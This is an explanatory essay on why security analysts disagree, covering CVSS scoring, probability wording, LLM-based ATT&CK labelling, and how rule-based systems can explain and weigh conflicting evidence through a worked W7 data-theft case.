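The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is supposed to give the same result whoever uses it. An evaluator answers eight questions about a software flaw, such as whether an attacker needs a user's help, and a formula turns the answers into a severity score from 0 to 10. Organisations use the score to help decide which flaws to fix first.

Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 people who use CVSS at work to score four flaws each. Within each of two groups, everyone read the same descriptions, so different evidence could not explain their different answers. Participants did worst on the Scope question, which asks whether exploiting a flaw in one component affects resources beyond that component's security boundary. For all five flaws on which the researchers examined Scope, about 60 per cent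 said no and 40 per cent said yes.

Participants disagreed with each other, and many also changed their own ratings over time. When 59 of them scored two of the same flaws again nine months later, 68 per cent gave at least one a different severity rating.

Clear guidance did not prevent this, because people often didn't know about it. One of the flaws lets an attacker plant harmful code on a web page that runs whenever somebody visits. The CVSS documentation states that the visit counts as user interaction, but only 58 per cent of participants scored it that way. About 30 per cent had never read the documentation. Those who consulted it while scoring did better on average, but years of experience with CVSS made no measurable difference. All the personal factors together explained only about 12 per cent of the variation in performance.

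The researchers picked questions that experts had found troublesome, so their results show how people handle hard cases rather than an average error rate. FIRST, the organisation that maintains CVSS, has since changed some of those questions. Version 4.0, released in November 2023, replaces Scope with separate questions about harm to the vulnerable system and harm to other systems.

Published scores also differ. *The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) compares scores from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) with those from the software vendors, researchers and other organisations that may publish their own. It covers 44,180 flaws that both the NVD and one of these organisations had scored by January 2025. For 73 per cent of the organisations, the typical (median) entry differed from the NVD's on at least one of the eight questions.

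Agreement has since improved on a looser measure, which counts a flaw as agreed when the NVD gives no score of its own. The share of organisations with a differing median entry fell from 48 per cent to 16 per cent after January 2025. Zhang and colleagues suggest that better descriptions may be responsible, but on this measure the share would also fall if the NVD scored fewer flaws itself.

They also asked the NVD, six of the organisations and seven other experts why the scores differed. Some blamed ambiguity in CVSS, and others pointed to thin descriptions or information that a vendor has and the NVD lacks. Some differences were correct. For example, a version of Linux that enables an extra security feature by default may be harder to attack, so its maker has reason to score a flaw lower.

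Ratings of one flaw in runC, a tool for running software in isolated containers, differed for several reasons. SUSE and Red Hat worked from one description and rated the attack as complex, while the NVD and Canonical worked from another and rated it as simple. Two analysts who had carried out the attack agreed that it was simple, but said that the attacker needs high privileges inside the container, a requirement that none of the four published scores reflected.

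### What "probable" means to the reader

Intelligence analysts have known for decades that people can agree on a likelihood word but mean different things by it. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the CIA's Sherman Kent described a 1951 estimate that there was a "serious possibility" of an attack on Yugoslavia. He asked the colleagues who had agreed to this wording what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

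ODNI's *Analytic Standards*, formally Intelligence Community Directive 203, deals with this by giving each term a range:

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
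| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

The directive encourages analysts to use terms from only one column in each product, so that readers don't look for a difference between "likely" and "probable".

The W7 case shows why the directive also keeps likelihood and confidence in separate sentences. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that somebody stole the data from W7, but has not seen the backup schedule. They could write, "Data theft is likely. Our confidence in this judgement is low, because we have not seen the backup schedule." If they wrote "we have low confidence that theft is likely", a reader might conclude that theft was unlikely. With a separate statement of confidence, the reader can also see that one more document could change the estimate a great deal.

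Security products don't follow this distinction. Virkud and colleagues describe a detection rule's "confidence" as the likelihood that an alert indicates an attack, which ODNI would call likelihood. Splunk gives its rules an explicit confidence score, while Elastic gives none. An intelligence analyst who reads "confidence: 70" in a SOC's report may therefore take it as a judgment about the sources when it is an estimate of how likely an attack is.

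A published scale helps only if readers apply it. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues tested whether they do in *Verbal probabilities: Very likely to be somewhat more confusing than numbers* (2019). They showed 924 people statements containing the directive's terms and asked what probabilities the statements conveyed. Some participants saw the words alone. Others saw the range in brackets after the term, could click to open the full table, or could hover over the term to see its range. On average, 32 per cent of interpretations matched the directive when participants saw the words alone, compared with 66 per cent when the range appeared in brackets. The clickable table and the hover text brought no substantial improvement.

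Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) found a similar benefit in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, which tested statements about climate change on readers in 24 countries. Without numbers, readers tended to interpret the terms as closer to 50 per cent than the IPCC intended. Printing the numerical ranges alongside the words brought interpretations closer to the official scale.

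Neither experiment tested security analysts at work, but the results suggest an easy improvement. SOCs could try printing "probable (55–80%)" on the alert itself instead of putting the definition behind a link. Even with the range printed beside the word, about a third of interpretations in the 2019 experiment did not match the scale. The number also doesn't define the event it applies to. Two people who read "exfiltration: 70 per cent" as the same probability may still disagree about whether it refers to a theft or to any outward transfer.

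### Language models as labellers

Language models could in principle apply one set of definitions to every report instead of following each vendor's habits. *A SoK for SoCs* (2026) surveyed 18 practitioners from five organisations and found that 13 saw a role for AI in matching events to ATT&CK techniques, but 16 doubted that AI could reliably filter raw logs.

To test models on real reports, Ryan and colleagues took 2,076 sentences from 83 accounts of security incidents. Two of the researchers labelled them with ATT&CK techniques, relabelled those where agreement was low, and settled the remaining disputes in a meeting. Their agreement averaged 0.68 on the kappa scale, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is much higher than the agreement between products, though the comparison is loose because the two researchers worked under one supervisor and labelled the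 same text. But 49 of the 114 techniques that appeared in the sentences fell below the researchers' quality threshold of 0.7.

The researchers then ran seven open models on the sentences. The best reached an F1 score of 0.22 out of 1. F1 combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels that it finds. Larger models did better, but changing the prompt made no statistically significant difference. The models dated from 2024 and 2025 and were run in compressed form, so the result may not hold for stronger systems. *CyberThreat-Eval* (2026), which tested models on tasks close to analysts' daily work, also found that models still had significant difficulty identifying ATT&CK techniques.

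Scores are much higher on narrower tasks. *SoK* (2025), a review of research on language models and honeypots (decoy computers that record what attackers do), cites a study in which GPT-4 labelled logs with techniques at 72 per cent accuracy. Another system in the review labelled commands with tactics, which are far fewer and broader than techniques, with more than 90 per cent accuracy. These figures aren't directly comparable with an F1 score, but they suggest that difficulty depends heavily on how fine the categories are and how messy the evidence is.

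*A Graph-Based Approach for Mapping Kernel-Level Telemetry to MITRE ATT&CK* (2026) tested whether giving a model the vocabulary helps. The researchers gave models detailed records of activity inside a computer's operating system and asked for five candidate labels. For one small security model, adding the ATT&CK taxonomy to the prompt raised the share of cases with a correct technique among the five from 49 to 56 per cent. For sub-techniques, the finer divisions within a technique, the share rose from 28 to 34 per cent. The researchers also found that an incomplete sequence of commands can reveal an attacker's broad aim, but that telling closely related sub-techniques apart requires the complete procedure, which better definitions can't supply if it is missing from the records.

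The human disagreements also limit what a buyer can learn from an accuracy score. If a model labelled the nslookup rule exactly as Splunk does, it would be marked wrong against Elastic's labels. Zhang and colleagues found this effect when they rebuilt a model that predicts CVSS answers from descriptions. On flaws scored by Wordfence, one of the organisations that publish their own scores, the model's accuracy on the user-interaction question was about 40 per cent lower than originally reported. A SOC should therefore test a labelling model on cases that its own analysts have labelled, after they have agreed on what the labels mean.

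### Which disagreements a stricter ontology can remove

Vague definitions are the easiest cause of disagreement to fix. Participants split 60 to 40 on Scope after reading the same description, and a formal definition can supply the clearer boundary they needed. But publishing the definition is not enough, as the web-page flaw showed. It works better if the evaluator answers a factual question, such as "Does the victim have to open a page?", and the software derives the CVSS answer from that. Evaluators can still get the fact wrong, but they no longer have to decide for themselves what "user interaction" means.

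An ontology could handle overlapping categories by allowing an event to belong to both and stating when each applies. "Exploitation for Privilege Escalation" and "Abuse Elevation Control Mechanism", for example, both seem to fit CVE-2021-4034, so declaring that no event can belong to both would force analysts into an arbitrary choice. If both were allowed, a reasoner would attach both labels to the event in every product that used the ontology, and a search for either would find it. Virkud and colleagues make the related recommendation that MITRE formalise the hidden relationships between techniques. This would remove much of the inconsistency if vendors adopted the same definitions and recorded the same facts.

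No ontology can remove disagreement that comes from different or missing evidence. The nslookup rules are partly a case of missing evidence, because the command alone doesn't show whether the attacker wanted to send instructions or extract data. The accurate label for the alert is "unusual use of nslookup, purpose unknown", which an ontology can at least include. Virkud and colleagues suggest choosing the technique when the alert fires, based on the surrounding activity, which would sometimes show the attacker's purpose.

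An ontology can also record what each assessor knew and which system they were assessing. This record would show that a Linux vendor and the NVD gave different scores because they had different configurations in mind, so neither has to correct the other. Two analysts may also accept the same definition of data theft but disagree about W7 because only one of them has read the backup schedule. A record of their sources will show the other analyst what to read, while rewriting the definition won't help them.

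## How can an analyst ask a rule-based system why it reached a conclusion?

An ontology can define "suspicious transfer" for an analyst, but when the system labels the W7 case a probable theft, the analyst also needs to know how it reached that conclusion. A rule-based system can explain this from its own records because it applies human-written rules to stored facts and can save each step. Researchers at Stanford University developed the basic method in the 1970s for MYCIN, a program that advised physicians on infections.

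### MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands

MYCIN worked backwards from a goal, such as identifying the organism that had infected a patient. It looked for rules that could reach the goal, then for the facts those rules needed, and asked the physician for any facts it could not derive. The physician could type WHY instead of answering.

Scott, Clancey and colleagues reproduce one such session in *Methods for Generating Explanations*. MYCIN displays a question about whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the physician types WHY. The program displays its current goal, which is to determine the organism's category. It then lists three established findings (how the organism stains, its shape and whether it needs oxygen) and a rule that if, in addition, the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strong evidence for a particular family of bacteria. A second WHY shows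 that the category is needed to identify the organism.

HOW works in the other direction, from a conclusion to the reasons for it. When the physician asks how MYCIN established the organism's oxygen needs, the program names the rule it used and the strength of the evidence. For the same question about the stain, the program replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question the physician answered.

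Both commands read from a history tree, which MYCIN builds during the session. Each entry is a goal, with the questions MYCIN asked and the rules it tried. The tree also records whether each rule succeeded and, if not, why. WHY moves up the tree towards the main goal, and HOW moves down towards the facts.

The WHY and HOW commands grew out of a debugging tool. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter by members of the project, Edward Shortliffe had added a command that displayed the current rule in program code. The team realised that physicians could use the display if it were in English, and Randall Davis later developed it into the two commands. A later survey of 200 physicians found that they considered good explanations the most important requirement for such a program. The survey did not test whether explanations improved their decisions.

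### The reason behind a rule

Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* reports that MYCIN's rules gave good advice, but their explanations were of surprisingly little use when he tried to teach medical students with them. For example, one rule tells the program not to prescribe the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. If a student asks why MYCIN rejected the drug for a six-year-old, it can only display the rule. It has no record of the reason for the rule, which is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth.

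A physician needs to know the reason for the rule to weigh stained teeth against an infection that no other available drug will treat. Otherwise, the physician can only follow the rule or ignore it.

The order of MYCIN's questions had a similar problem. The program tried the rules for a goal in the order in which people had entered them, so there was often no medical reason why a question about alcoholism, say, came before one about steroids. Clancey therefore distinguished three kinds of missing knowledge: the strategy for tackling a case, the structure that organises diseases and findings, and the support for each rule. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, his original report, argues that recording all three makes a system easier to understand and modify.

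Clancey found that when a rule follows from a definition, an identifying property or an everyday fact, saying so is usually enough to justify it. Rules that depend on a cause need an account of how the cause works. That account can be hard to get, because physicians often could not explain why a rule they followed was correct. The builders of a system may have to research the reasons as well as write them down.

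William Swartout made much the same criticism of a program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug. He answered it in *XPLAIN: A System for Creating and Explaining Expert Consulting Programs* (1983). Instead of writing the advice program by hand, he gave the computer two bodies of knowledge and had it write the program:

- The domain model contained facts about causes. For example, digitalis makes heart cells more likely to fire on their own, and so does a high level of calcium in the blood. Too much of this can cause a fatal disturbance of the heartbeat.
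- The domain principles contained general methods. For example, if a finding makes the drug's dangerous effect more likely, check for that finding and reduce the dose if it is present.

XPLAIN's program writer combined a principle with causal facts to produce a step that checks calcium and lowers the dose if calcium is high. It also stored which principle and facts it had used for that step. If a physician asked why the program needed the calcium level, XPLAIN could explain the danger to the heart. A rule trace would show only that the next step used calcium.

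The program and its explanations came from the same knowledge, so correcting the model and regenerating the program would update both. However, someone has to write the causal knowledge precisely enough for a computer to generate a program from it. Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) instead built a prototype that reasoned directly from causal rules. It tailored explanations to the user by using ratings of how complex and how important each piece of knowledge was.

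### The rules for W7

Four rules are enough to take the system from the facts about W7 to its conclusion:

- R1: If a machine sends at least 1 GB to an address that is not approved, the transfer is suspicious.
- R2: If someone logs in to an account from an unusual country, the account is compromised.
- R3: If an account's password appears in a leak, the account is compromised.
- R4: If a machine makes a suspicious transfer and its user's account is compromised, the case is a probable data theft.

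The 4 GB transfer (f1) and the check on address A (f2) trigger R1. Either the foreign login (f3) or the leaked password (f5) is enough to conclude that the account is compromised. R4 then combines the two results.

Clancey's distinction shows which of these rules need more justification. R1 restates the ontology's definition of a suspicious transfer, so an analyst who questions it only needs to see the definition. R3 depends on the causal claim that a leaked password lets an outsider log in as the user, provided the password still works. If the system stored that reason with the rule, the analyst would see why the missing date of the leak matters. R2 has a similar weakness, since the user may have been travelling.

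### Finding a justification

A HOW command shows the steps that the system happened to take, whereas a justification is a set of facts and rules from which the conclusion follows, but would no longer follow if any one of them were removed. A program can find a justification by starting with everything on file and removing each statement in turn, putting it back only if the conclusion no longer follows without it.

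| Statement removed | Does "probable data theft" still follow? | Action |
|---|---|---|
| f1, the transfer | No | Restore |
| f2, the check on A | No | Restore |
| f3, the foreign login | Yes, because f5 and R3 still show a compromised account | Leave out |
| f4, the backup | Yes | Leave out |
| f5, the leaked password | No, because f3 has already gone | Restore |
| R1 | No | Restore |
| R2 | Yes, because it has no login to apply to | Leave out |
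| R3 | No | Restore |
| R4 | No | Restore |

This leaves f1, f2, f5, R1, R3 and R4. Removing any one of the six would lose the conclusion, so together they form a justification.

The order of removal affects the result. If the program had tried removing f5 before f3, it would have dropped the leaked password and kept the login, producing a second justification made up of f1, f2, f3, R1, R2 and R4. An analyst who sees only the first justification might discover that the leaked password was six years old and dismiss the alert without knowing that the login also supports it. Seeing only one justification can therefore lead to under-reliance.

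### Finding all of them

To be sure of finding every justification, a program can run a hitting-set search. Raymond Reiter developed the method for diagnosing faults in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (1987), and Kalyanpur, Parsia and colleagues applied it to ontologies in *Finding All Justifications of OWL DL Entailments* (2007). It rests on the fact that any other justification must lack at least one statement from the justification already found. If it contained all of them, it would not be a smallest set. For W7, the search goes as follows:

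1. Start from the justification with the leaked password. Remove each of its six statements in turn from the full set of nine, and test whether the conclusion still follows.
2. Without f1, f2, R1 or R4, it doesn't, so those four branches of the search end there.
3. Without f5 or R3, the conclusion still follows, and the deletion method finds the justification with the foreign login.
4. On those two branches, remove each statement of the second justification as well. The conclusion fails every time, so there is no third justification.

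A hitting set contains at least one statement from every justification, so removing those statements removes all support for the conclusion. If the analyst trusts the rules and doubts only the facts, the minimal hitting sets are f1 alone, f2 alone, and f3 and f5 together. The analyst can use these sets to decide what to check. One phone call to the network team about address A could remove all the support, whereas anyone challenging the finding of a compromised account has to explain both the login and the leaked password.

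Finding every justification can take too long in larger cases. Suppose a conclusion depends on ten steps of an attack, and both the firewall and the workstation logged each step. A justification needs one of the two log entries for each step, so 20 entries produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 justifications. With 20 steps there are more than a million. A faster algorithm can't solve this, because just printing the list would take too long. No analyst would read the whole list anyway, so a practical system has to show a few justifications or summarise them.

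### Doubting one source

A provenance polynomial compactly summarizes all the ways a system can derive a result. *Provenance Semirings* (Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen, 2007) introduced the method for databases. The method gives each fact a symbol, multiplies the symbols of facts that a derivation needs together, and adds the products for alternative derivations.

The suspicious transfer needs both f1 and f2, so its polynomial is f1·f2. The compromised account needs f3 or f5, so its polynomial is f3 + f5. Probable data theft needs both results:

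f1·f2·(f3 + f5) = f1·f2·f3 + f1·f2·f5

Each term on the right lists the facts in one of the two justifications. The rules are missing because we have assumed they are correct, but an analyst who doubts a rule can give it a symbol too.

To count the derivations, replace every fact the analyst accepts with 1 and every fact they reject with 0.

| What the analyst rejects | Calculation | Derivations left |
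|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1·1·(1 + 1) | 2 |
| f3, the foreign login | 1·1·(0 + 1) | 1 |
| f3 and f5 | 1·1·(0 + 0) | 0 |
| f2, the check on A | 1·0·(1 + 1) | 0 |

Suppose the analyst learns that the user was abroad on business, which explains the login. The conclusion still follows, but only because of the leaked password, so the date of the leak now matters much more. If the analyst instead finds that whoever checked A had looked up the wrong address, these facts and rules no longer support calling the transfer a probable theft, though it could still be one.

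The number of derivations doesn't measure how likely a theft is. The two derivations here share f1 and f2, so a mistake in either fact would undermine both. The analyst also can't put probabilities straight into the polynomial. If f3 had a probability of 0.9 and f5 of 0.8, their sum would be 1.7, and a probability can't exceed 1.

The polynomial also shows which facts the system did not use. The scheduled backup, f4, does not appear in it, so adding or removing f4 does not change the result. This warns the analyst that these rules cannot count the backup as evidence against the conclusion.

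The factored form on the left also avoids the problem of the million justifications. For the 20-step attack, it is a product of 20 brackets with two log entries in each, which fits on a few lines. A program can calculate from it without writing out the full list.

An intelligence agency could also use the same polynomial to work out who is allowed to see a conclusion. Suppose f3 came from a secret source and the other facts are unclassified. The program takes the highest classification among facts that a derivation needs together, and the lowest among alternatives. The bracket (f3 + f5) is therefore unclassified, and so is the conclusion, because f1, f2 and f5 support it without the secret source. The agency could brief a reader who has no clearance, as long as it gave only that derivation. A person would still have to check that the conclusion did not reveal the secret in some other way.

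### "Why not?" and "what if?"

A missing alert may puzzle an analyst more than one that appears. Suppose another workstation, W8, also sent 4 GB to A that night, but the system classified the transfer only as suspicious, not as a probable theft. To explain why, the program works backwards from the missing conclusion to R4, which requires a compromised account. R2 or R3 could have established that, but neither applied because the SOC has no record of an unusual login or a leaked password for W8's user. Either fact would have been enough to conclude that the transfer was a probable theft.

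MYCIN answered such questions in much the same way. As Scott and colleagues describe, it looked for the rules that would have led to the missing decision and reported why it could not use them.

An analyst can get a shorter explanation by asking why the system flagged W7 but not W8. The system can then leave out everything the two machines have in common. Both sent 4 GB to an unapproved address, so the explanation only needs to include the login and the leaked password.

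The analyst may also ask why the system chose theft over a misdirected backup. None of the four rules can conclude "misdirected backup", so an accurate answer is that the system never considered it. Listing the evidence for theft instead would give the false impression that the system had considered a backup and rejected it.

To answer a "what if" question, the program changes the facts and reasons again. If A were an approved address, R1 would not apply and the conclusion would lose its support. The program has to withdraw f2 before adding the approval, because the W7 ontology does not allow A to be both approved and unapproved. The program can use the polynomial to answer questions about removing existing facts, but if the analyst adds a fact, it may have to run the rules again to find new derivations.

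Several different changes can reverse the same conclusion. The system would not have called W7 a probable theft if A had been approved, if the transfer had been under 1 GB, or if there had been neither a foreign login nor a leaked password. Teze, Paredes and colleagues (2023), in *Engineering User-centered Explanations to Query Answers in Ontology-driven Socio-technical Systems*, note that this is a recognised drawback of such explanations, since each is true but different. A program that shows only one should choose it carefully, because the SOC can check today whether A was approved, whereas the size of the transfer is already settled.

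### Choosing the kind of explanation

Teze and colleagues let the user first choose the source of an explanation, such as the facts, the rules or both, and then choose one or two of seven styles, which include justifications, contrasts, "what if" explanations and statistics. For W7, a justification drawn only from facts might list f1, f2 and f5, which would suit an analyst who wants to check the evidence. One drawn only from rules would list R1, R3 and R4, which would suit an engineer who suspects a bad rule.

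One style of explanation can also build on the output of another. For example, the program might answer a "what if" question by creating an altered set of facts, then justify the new conclusion. Teze and colleagues examined all 21 pairs of styles to see which make sense together and in what order.

Their contrasts are weaker than the comparison between W7 and W8. In one example, a system that detects hate speech explains why it classed John as a "hater" by pointing out that it also classed Paul, who is similar, as one. This shows that the system is consistent, but not what about John led to the classification. A second request, for justifications, would reveal the rules behind each classification.

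The example also shows a limit of rule-based explanations. One rule flags a post as suspected hate speech if it targets somebody and a statistical classifier's score for offensive language is above 0.5. The justification can show that the post scored 0.6, but the rules can't explain the score. Teze and colleagues use a separate method to show which words contributed most to the score. They validated their framework with two worked examples, on hate speech and cyberbullying, so we don't yet know whether SOC analysts would build their own explanations during a busy shift.

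The Explanation Ontology covers a wider range of explanations. Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues (2020) created it in *Explanation Ontology* to help system designers work out which explanations their users need and what data each kind requires. The first version had nine types. Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues added six more in an expanded version, published in 2023 under the same main title. The table applies all fifteen to W7.

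| Type of explanation | A question it could answer about W7 |
|---|---|
| Case based | In which similar cases did the system reach this conclusion? |
| Contextual | What else was going on, such as a business trip? |
| Contrastive | Why theft and not a misdirected backup? |
| Counterfactual | What if A were an approved address? |
| Everyday | Why does this conclusion make sense, in ordinary terms? |
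| Scientific | What research links leaked passwords to data theft? |
| Simulation based | What would happen if we disconnected W7? |
| Statistical | What share of similar alerts turned out to be thefts? |
| Trace based | Which steps led to the conclusion? |
| Data | What data did the system use, and how? |
| Rationale | What were the reasons, in terms a non-specialist can follow? |
| Safety and performance | What did the developers do to make the system reliable? |
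| Impact | How will this conclusion affect W7's user? |
| Fairness | Is the system biased against staff who travel? |
| Responsibility | Who can review the decision? |

Our five facts and four rules are enough for the trace and counterfactual explanations, and for part of the data explanation. Most of the other explanations need information that a rule base doesn't contain, such as the outcomes of past alerts or the name of a reviewer. A designer who checks the table before building the system can plan to collect this information.

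The ontology defines each type of explanation by what it must contain. A contrastive explanation, for example, needs two possible recommendations, with facts that support one and facts that would have led to the other. In Chari and colleagues' example, a physician asks why a system recommends drug B over drug A. The supporting fact is that the guidelines prefer drug B. The fact against drug A is that it is not sufficient for the patient's high blood sugar. If a system stores its explanation in this form, a reasoner can classify it as contrastive.

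Designers and analysts can then retrieve what the system has stored with SPARQL, the W3C's query language for this kind of data. A query describes a pattern with blanks in it, and the database returns everything that fits. This simplified query asks for the grounds of the assessment of W7:

```
SELECT ?ground
WHERE {
  ?explanation a :TraceBasedExplanation .
  ?explanation :explains :W7Assessment .
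  ?explanation :isBasedOn ?ground .
}
```

The words that begin with question marks are the blanks. The first line of the pattern looks for a trace-based explanation, the second restricts the search to the W7 assessment, and the third finds what the explanation is based on. If the system stored the derivation that uses the leaked password, the query would return f1, f2, f5, R1, R3 and R4. It would not find the foreign login, because SPARQL retrieves stored explanations and does not search for new justifications.

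*An Ontology-Enabled Approach for User-Centered and Knowledge-Enabled Explanations of AI Systems* (Chari, 2024) gives a similar query for a model of medical spending. The query retrieves three conditions that the system associates with high costs: poor self-reported health, limited physical functioning, and health insurance. An analyst is unlikely to write such queries by hand, so a SOC would need to put the common ones behind buttons or have software translate ordinary questions into them.

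There is little evidence that the ontology helps. Chari tested whether it could answer a list of questions that designers might ask, and consulted two system designers from her own laboratory, who suggested clearer wording for some of the questions. This suggests that the ontology can represent explanations, but not that those explanations help anyone make better decisions.

In a small study for the 2020 paper, Chari and colleagues interviewed three diabetes specialists, built a prototype from their requirements, and then examined how clinicians reasoned about a complex patient. More than half of the explanations the clinicians needed were everyday or contextual. The everyday ones often drew on clinical experience, which is similar to the knowledge Clancey found missing from MYCIN's rules. If security analysts have similar needs, rule traces alone will leave many of their questions unanswered.

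### Whether people can follow the answers

A justification contains nothing superfluous, but it can still be very hard to understand. Matthew Horridge and his colleagues have used this example from an ontology about films:

- Nothing is both a person and a film.
- Everything with an R rating is a "cat film".
- Every cat film is a film.
- A thing has an R rating exactly when it has a thriller script or all its violence levels are high.
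- Anything that has a violence level is a film.

These five statements entail that no people exist. Suppose there is a person called Ann. If Ann has a violence level, the last statement makes her a film. If she has none, "all her violence levels are high" is true, because she has no violence level that isn't high. So she has an R rating, which also makes her a film. But no person can be a film, so Ann can't exist. The mistake is in the definition of an R rating, and many readers would not find it even while looking at all five statements.

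In *The Cognitive Complexity of OWL Justifications* (2011), Horridge, Bail and colleagues developed a score to predict how hard a justification is to understand. They tested it by asking people who knew OWL whether sets of statements entailed particular conclusions. The score predicted reasonably well which items people would find difficult, but it was wrong about some. A SOC could use a score like this to choose which of several justifications to show first. But few Tier 1 analysts have the participants' training in OWL, so they would probably find more of the justifications difficult.

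The W7 justifications should be much easier to understand, because each rule leads directly to the next and none depends on a condition that holds only because nothing violates it. A system can make them easier still by showing the intermediate results, "suspicious transfer" and "compromised account", which divide the six statements into two short arguments and a final step. An analyst can then accept one argument and question the other.

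Lim, Dey and Avrahami compared kinds of explanation in *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems* (2009). More than 200 participants saw examples of how a system behaved, with automatically generated explanations, and then took a test of how well they understood it. Those who were told why the system acted as it did understood it better and trusted it more. Those who were told why it did not act differently understood it less well than the "why" group, but still performed adequately.

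One possible reason is that a "why" explanation describes a single route to the conclusion, while a complete "why not" explanation has to show how every route failed. For W8, the analyst has to understand that R2 and R3 could both have applied but neither did. This suggests that a SOC should show the "why" explanation by default and offer "why not" on request, preferably as a comparison with a similar case. However, the participants were not security analysts, and the systems they learned about were simple. Their greater trust is not necessarily an advantage either, because the explanation of W7 would be just as easy to follow if the backup had caused the transfer.

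## How can a system justify a judgement when the evidence conflicts?

The four rules for W7 led to "probable data theft" but did not cover the scheduled backup. Another rule could cover it, but under entailment new evidence cannot overturn a conclusion, because anything that follows from a set of facts and rules still follows when more facts are added. Suppose a colleague discovers that the backup job sent the files to address A. The software can store this discovery, but the old facts still trigger R1, R3 and R4, so "probable data theft" still follows.

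Entailment also treats every recorded fact as true. The rules use the leaked password the same way whether the report of the leak came from the police or an anonymous post. Contradictory reports cause a worse problem, because in standard logic a contradiction entails every statement.

Intelligence analysts routinely work with doubtful and contradictory reports, so they need defeasible reasoning, in which a conclusion holds only until a good enough objection defeats it. Software can do this by weighing the evidence for and against each hypothesis, or by working out which arguments survive the objections to them.

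### From an observation to a tested hypothesis

Tecuci, Marcu and colleagues (2019), in *Toward a Computational Theory of Evidence-Based Reasoning for Instructable Cognitive Agents*, describe a weighing method that they have built into software for intelligence analysis and cyber defence. It has three stages:

1. The analyst or the software proposes hypotheses that would explain an observation. For example, a ship that disappears from the automatic tracking system may be transferring goods covertly, fishing illegally or hiding from pirates.
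2. Each hypothesis guides a search for evidence. The analyst asks what else would be observable if the hypothesis were true, and splits it into simpler sub-hypotheses until each is easy to check.
3. The software weighs the evidence for and against each sub-hypothesis, then combines the results.

New evidence can suggest new hypotheses, so the stages repeat. Because an observation may have a huge number of possible explanations, Tecuci and colleagues propose reasoning in short steps and pursuing only the most promising hypothesis after each. For W7, the software might first test whether a person or a scheduled job started the transfer and then, only if the evidence pointed to a person, test whether that person was the user or an intruder. This saves a lot of work, but a mistake at the first step could make the software miss the correct explanation.

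In *Shared Model of Sense-making for Human-Machine Collaboration* (Tecuci, 2021), the analyst and the software share the same cycle. The analyst teaches the software by working through a case, such as the possible production of chemical weapons, and the software gets better at interpreting other cases.

### A small tree for W7

The 2019 paper combines evidence with minimums and maximums:

- The force of an item of evidence is the lower of its credibility (how likely it is to be true) and its relevance (how strongly it would support the hypothesis if true).
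- If several items favour the same hypothesis, their combined force is that of the strongest item.
- If a hypothesis needs several sub-hypotheses to be true together, their joint probability is that of the weakest.

Suppose the hypothesis is that an intruder stole the data. It needs two sub-hypotheses: A is not a legitimate destination, and an outsider was using the account. The strengths below are invented.

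| Sub-hypothesis | Evidence | Credibility | Relevance | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is not a legitimate destination | f2, the check on A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| An outsider was using the account | f3, the foreign login | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| An outsider was using the account | f5, the leaked password | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Support for the outsider sub-hypothesis is the higher of 0.6 and 0.5, which is 0.6. Support for the two sub-hypotheses together is the lower of 0.8 and 0.6, again 0.6. The step from them to theft has its own relevance, say 0.9, because an outsider who sends files to a strange address is very probably stealing them. Support for theft is therefore the lower of 0.6 and 0.9, which is 0.6.

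This result is easy to explain because minimums and maximums always return a number that somebody entered, in this case the relevance of the foreign login. An analyst who wants to change the result should therefore start with that number, perhaps by asking whether the user was travelling. Checking address A again would make no difference, even if it raised the credibility of f2 to 1.

Under this simple rule, the leaked password adds nothing to the result, although most people would be more suspicious of an account with both a leaked password and a foreign login. Taking the maximum prevents ten copies of one report from counting as ten reports, but it also discards independent evidence.

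The minimum rule, by contrast, can overestimate the probability of a theory with many parts, because it counts only the least probable one. If a theory needs ten independent things to be true and each has a probability of 0.8, the rule gives the theory a probability of 0.8, but multiplying the probabilities gives about 0.11. The rule can therefore make an elaborate conspiracy theory look much more probable than it is.

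The backup counts against theft. If its credibility is 0.9 and its relevance 0.5, its force is 0.5, compared with 0.6 for the case for theft. Tecuci and colleagues say their method balances the two sides but don't give the formula. Subtracting one from the other would leave almost no support for theft, while counting only the stronger side would leave it at 0.6. A buyer should ask which rule a tool uses, since conflicting evidence is the main reason to want such a tool.

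### Who supplies the strengths

The strengths come from the analyst on the case or the expert who taught the software. Tecuci and colleagues provide patterns that break the judgement into smaller ones. For example, an eyewitness's credibility depends on competence (whether they could observe and understand the event), veracity (whether they are telling the truth) and accuracy. If all three are established, the pattern treats credibility as certain. Competence and veracity without accuracy make it only "likely", and veracity alone makes it "barely likely".

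The pattern would help if W7's user told the SOC, "I didn't log in from abroad." The user may be honest but not know that their phone connects through a server in another country. An analyst who considers only honesty would give the statement too much credibility.

A figure such as 0.6 looks like a measurement, even though it began as somebody's guess. The software built by Tecuci and colleagues avoids this by using words such as "likely" instead of numbers. Minimums and maximums work equally well on words, because they only require the levels to be in order. But the method still compares credibility with relevance on one scale. These are quite different things, and an analyst has no obvious way to check a judgement that a report is less credible than it is relevant.

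A SOC that prefers numbers can at least show how much the result depends on them. If the relevance of the foreign login could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.8, the support for theft ranges from 0.5 to 0.8, and showing that range would be more honest than showing only 0.6.

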